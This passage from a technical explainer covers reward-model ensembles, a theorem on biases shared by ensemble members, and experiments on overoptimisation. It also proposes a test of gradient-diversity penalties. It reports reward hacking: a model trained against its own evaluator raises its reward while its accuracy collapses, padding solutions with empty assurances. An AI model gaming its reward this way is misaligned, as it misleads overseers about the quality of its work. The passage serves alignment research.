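The nuclear norm is the sum of the stacked weight matrix's singular values, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If two members each have a single row and both rows are (1, 0), the ratio of the nuclear norm to the Frobenius norm is 1. If the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the ratio is 1.41. The term therefore compares the members' weights, and Gillis and colleagues found that weights can differ greatly while predictions barely change.

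The diversity term raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at predicting human preferences only slightly, from 71.0% to 72.0%, and left a much smaller model's accuracy at 69.7%. It had a clearer effect on how much the ensemble members disagreed during chatbot training. Without the term, disagreement rose quickly at first and then did little to separate good answers from those of an overoptimised chatbot. Adding the term made disagreement rise more steadily as the chatbot moved away from its starting point.

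Zhai and colleagues trained a summarising model to maximise the diverse ensemble's mean score, and the model still overoptimised badly. Subtracting a multiple of the members' standard deviation from the score stopped this, so diversity evidently helps little if the score ignores disagreement. They judged quality with a larger reward model, which may have its own flaws. Their main comparison was with ordinary training on a single reward model, so it does not separate the benefit of the diversity term from that of the subtraction.

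Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, instead obtained variety inside one reward model by training several specialised subnetworks and one shared subnetwork, then merging them into a single network. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the two larger versions generally led to better answers than four reward models trained from different seeds, whether those four were combined by their mean, their lowest score or a score reduced for disagreement. In some runs, answer quality still peaked and then fell. The larger model that judged the answers was trained on the same preference data, so it could also have missed errors that came from those data.

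### Errors that every member shares

A theorem by Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, describes what happens as an ensemble of reward models grows. It assumes that someone trains n models independently by the same procedure, averages their scores, and finds the best policy for that average. This policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

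original probability × exp(score / β)

where β sets how strongly training resists moving away from the original model. As n grows, the policy's true quality approaches that of a policy fitted to the average score the procedure would produce over endless repetitions. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the procedure is right on average, the ensemble approaches the ideal policy. If it is biased, the ensemble approaches a policy fitted to the bias.

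Suppose the original model is equally likely to give a correct answer, worth 1, or a plausible wrong one, worth 0. The reward models score the correct answer accurately but give the wrong one 1.5 on average. The policy fitted to these scores gives the wrong answer 62% of the time with β = 1 and 88% of the time with β = 0.25. Adding members only brings the ensemble's score for the wrong answer closer to 1.5. Taking the lowest score or subtracting the standard deviation would not help if all the members had the same bias, because they would not disagree.

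*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar effect in practice. Rentschler and Roberts trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on school mathematics problems without showing it the correct answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator gave to "Yes" when asked whether a solution's answer was correct. With the model as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled up with empty assurances and repetitions of the final answer.

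The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and three fixed models from other developers. These probably differed from one another more than networks that vary only in random seed. Averaging log probabilities also gives a doubtful evaluator extra influence. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and one gives it 1%, the average corresponds to a probability of 31%. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still fell as the reward rose, because the model found patterns of bad reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted.

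Giving the evaluator a few correct answers helped more. In Rentschler and Roberts's runs with a single evaluator, accuracy stayed stable through the extended training when the evaluator had the true answers to 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when it had 1%.

### An experiment that would test gradient penalties

These 2026 results cover ensembling but not gradient-cosine penalties. The theorem assumes that members are independent, but a penalty trains them together and may change their average. EDAC's penalty changes it directly by pushing the critics' average gradient towards zero. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether such a penalty could reduce a shared bias in reward models.

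Text is discrete, so it has no action gradients, but score differences between actions can replace them. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts EDAC to a fixed list of actions by computing how much each critic's estimate would change if the agent switched to each alternative, then penalising the cosine similarity between the critics' lists of changes. For a chatbot, the lists could contain score differences between several answers to the same prompt. These should be answers that nobody has compared, because on labelled pairs the penalty would push ensemble members away from the correct ranking.

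The experiment would train reward models on the same preferences at several values of λ, including 0, and then train a chatbot against each ensemble well past the point where quality usually starts to fall. It would need to try combining the members' scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, since Zhai and colleagues' results suggest that the scoring rule matters as much as the members. It could test the chatbots on problems with checkable answers to avoid using another reward model as judge. The independently trained ensemble should get the same amount of computing, and its level of caution should be tuned equally well. The penalty would have helped if it kept accuracy higher than the independent ensemble did at the same distance from the original model.

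Tests should also vary the source of the bias. If the preferred answers in the training data are both better and longer, a penalty might produce one member that relies on quality and another that relies on length. But if people preferred long wrong answers to short correct ones, the labels contain the bias, and every member that fits them will learn it.
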